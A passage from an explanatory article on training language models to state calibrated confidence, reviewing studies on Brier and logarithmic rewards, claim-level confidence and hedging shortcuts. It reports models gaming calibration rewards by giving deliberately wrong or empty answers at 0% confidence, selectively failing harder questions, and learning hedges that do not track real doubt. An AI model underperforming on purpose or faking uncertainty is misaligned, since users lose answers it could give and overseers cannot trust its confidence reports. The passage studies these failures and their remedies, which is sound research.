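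One training experiment produced something close to the first row. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. In one version, they first trained the model for accuracy, then used the Brier score to train only its statements of confidence. It got 62.0% of the questions right and had an ECE of 8 points, which looks respectable. But its AUROC was 0.53, barely above chance, and its Brier score was 0.24, about what it would have scored by saying "62%" every time.

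A model can also look calibrated by being confident about everything. A version trained only for accuracy reported 85–100% confidence in almost everything. Its calibration appeared excellent on a test of common sense, where it got about 90% right, but it was badly overconfident elsewhere.

The Brier score has its own weakness because its uncertainty term depends on accuracy. A model that is right 95% of the time and always says "95%" scores about 0.05, far better than the model with two useful levels of confidence. Evaluators comparing models of different accuracy should therefore report resolution or AUROC separately. AUROC can't replace a calibration score, though, because it depends only on the order of the confidence levels. A model that said "99%" and "98%" instead of "90%" and "30%" would have the same AUROC.

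### Rewards that make a model fail on purpose

The uncertainty term also falls to 0 if a model gets everything wrong. If the only training reward is the negative Brier score, a deliberately wrong answer given at 0% confidence earns 0, the best possible reward. An answer with a 60% chance of being right, given at 60% confidence, earns −0.24 on average, so training would favor the deliberately wrong answer.

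Damani and colleagues saw this happen when they applied such a reward to the whole response. The model's accuracy fell from 63% to 0%, but its calibration was perfect because it gave empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (July 2026) found the same thing on a larger scale in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B, another small model, on two sets of mathematics problems and two versions of HotpotQA. Accuracy fell to 0.03% or less on every dataset and at every level of difficulty when either the Brier or the logarithmic score was the only reward. They also trained Qwen 3 4B and Gemma 4 E2B on some of the datasets, and report that the results largely matched their theory.

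The remedy is to add a reward for being right. Damani and colleagues give 1 point for a right answer and subtract the Brier score. Under this rule, an answer that has probability *q* of being right and states *q* as its confidence earns *q*² on average.

Suppose a model assigns a 60% probability to Rome and 25% to Paris. Answering "Rome, 60%" scores 0.36 on average, "Paris, 25%" scores about 0.06, and a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence scores 0. The scoring therefore rewards the model for giving its best answer and stating its confidence honestly.

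This works only if the reward for being right is large enough. Damani and colleagues prove that it must be at least as large as the extra loss a right answer can incur, compared with a wrong one at the same confidence. For the Brier score, that extra loss is (1 − *r*)² − *r*², or 1 − 2*r*, where *r* is the stated confidence. It never exceeds 1, so 1 point is enough. For the logarithmic score it has no limit. These are the expected rewards for an honest answer, where a deliberate error at 0% always earns 0:

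| Chance of being right | Brier only | Correctness and Brier | Correctness and double Brier | Correctness and logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 60% | −0.24 | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 90% | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

With double the Brier penalty, failing on purpose is the better choice below 50% confidence. With the logarithmic score, it is better below about 65%. Tan and colleagues tested whether models find this out, using a version of HotpotQA from which they had removed some of the source paragraphs. These are the accuracy figures for Qwen 2.5 3B:

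| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and double Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and logarithmic | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

With double the Brier penalty, accuracy fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, which is consistent with the model choosing which questions to fail. The model sometimes answered "Unknown" with 0% confidence. A user would see that as an abstention, so calling the behavior "deliberately wrong" makes it sound worse than it is, but the user still loses answers the model could have given.

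An incentive to fail doesn't always make accuracy collapse. Both faulty rewards drove accuracy to nearly zero on one set of mathematics problems, but did little damage on the other set and on ordinary HotpotQA. Damani and colleagues also found no collapse on HotpotQA when the reward combined correctness with the logarithmic score, although the same reward produced 0% accuracy on a toy guessing task. Tan and colleagues prevented the logarithmic score from doing harm by weighting it at about 0.19, which removes the incentive to fail except when confidence is below about 0.5%.

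On HotpotQA, training with the combined correctness and Brier reward instead of for accuracy alone cut the ECE from 37 points to 3 and raised AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69, while accuracy fell only from 63.0% to 62.1%. On six other datasets, the ECE fell from 46 points to 21, which is still high. The model's confidence also remained inconsistent on some of them. When it gave different answers to the same question on repeated attempts, its confidence in those answers often added up to more than 100%.

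The Brier score on HotpotQA was 0.21. The uncertainty term is about 0.235 at that accuracy, so the model's varying confidence removed only about a tenth of it. Training stopped the blanket hedging, but the model's confidence was still a fairly weak indicator of which answers were right.

### Training confidence claim by claim

A long answer contains many claims, and a single reward for the whole answer gives the model little guidance about each one. *Think Through Uncertainty*, from April 2026, trained Llama 3.1 8B to attach a confidence to every claim. The researchers first tried rewarding truth and calibration together. With *z* = 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, and *r* for the stated confidence, each claim earned

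*z* + 1 − (*z* − *r*)² − *ε*,

where *ε*, set at 0.6 in the main experiments, is a charge meant to discourage padding. On paper, a false claim at 0% confidence earns 0.4 points, so a model could raise its reward by adding claims it knew to be false.

The model instead became confident about nearly everything, with about 95% of its confidence scores above 0.9. Training had made most of its claims true, so high confidence was usually justified. The training algorithm also compared whole answers, and their rewards differed mainly because some answers contained more true claims than others. Accurate confidence affected the reward too little for the model to learn it well.

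The researchers then separated the two goals. After teaching the model to produce relevant, checkable claims, they showed it pairs of answers with the same claims but different confidence, and trained it to prefer the version with corrected confidence. In the last stage, they gave 0.4 points for each true claim and subtracted 0.6 for each false one, so a claim was worth including only if it was more than 60% likely to be true. They applied this reward only to the words of the claims, to avoid disturbing the confidence scores.

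These are the results on FactBench, a benchmark of long answers:

| Training | True claims | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 78.1% | 0.157 | 0.605 |
| First stage, then the best joint reward | 83.9% | 0.143 | 0.621 |
| First stage, then confidence alone with the joint method's algorithm | 78.5% | 0.136 | 0.602 |
| All three separate stages | 84.4% | 0.136 | 0.667 |

The last two versions have the same ECE, but only the last one is noticeably better at separating true claims from false ones, so the paper gives more weight to AUROC. Even so, an AUROC of 0.667 is modest.

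On biographies, the original model was better calibrated than the fully trained one (ECE of 0.124 against 0.189). The paper attributes this to the original model's uniformly low confidence, which matched its low accuracy. That can't be the whole explanation, since the original model's AUROC was also slightly higher (0.691 against 0.676). The clear gain from training was in accuracy, as the share of true claims rose from 45.7% to 65.9%.

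### Hedging without knowing

Measuring discrimination doesn't catch every shortcut. Suppose the model that says "90%" on half its answers and "30%" on the rest gives the first figure for every geography answer and the second for every history answer. Its AUROC is about 0.81 overall but 0.5 within each subject, because its confidence reflects only which subject is harder and can't separate right answers from wrong ones within a subject.

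Programs that predict a model's errors can learn such shortcuts. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) gives the example of a model that usually answers questions about people's fields of work incorrectly. A detector trained on its answers may learn to flag every question of that type. Similarly, if a model is weak on history but knows a lot about Abraham Lincoln, the detector may still flag its answers about Lincoln. The hedging at every rare name that Yona and colleagues predict would be the same kind of shortcut.

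An evaluator can test for this by calculating AUROC separately for each subject, or by comparing questions with equally rare names. The evaluator can also have a second model predict the first model's errors from the questions alone. If it predicts them as well as the first model's hedges do, those hedges are not evidence of self-knowledge.

Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, argue that because training can change a model's text in any way, a model can learn to write "I'm not certain" without learning when it is wrong. In their example, someone asks what a Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. The question is the same whether or not the study exists. If a supervisor lacks the resources to check the answer, a made-up summary earns the same reward in either case, so training can't teach the model to answer when the study exists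 and abstain when it doesn't.

The proof does only limited damage to the case for hedging. It counts only a right answer or an abstention as honest, although "I'm not sure this study exists" would be appropriate in both worlds. It also assumes that the supervisor can't check the answer, but in Damani's experiments the reward depended on known answers, and the model's written confidence became more informative. The proof applies best to training on questions that nobody checks, where the rewards for a confident invention and a well-placed hedge may depend only on which the supervisor prefers.

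Mason and Anand also asked models from four families how confident they were in their answers. The AUROC was between 0.28 and 0.36, so the models tended to report higher confidence when they were wrong. The questions included plausible inventions, such as a syndrome with a made-up name, which may have made the results worse than on ordinary questions. Signals from the text, including hedges and length, never exceeded an AUROC of 0.70, even when combined.

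A measure based on the model's next-word probabilities reached 0.757. Mason and Anand argue that this signal is harder to fake, because a model under standard training can't easily change it without also changing its own accuracy. Evaluators could use it to check whether hedges reflect real doubt, but only if developers provide the probabilities, and Mason and Anand see the industry moving towards less access.
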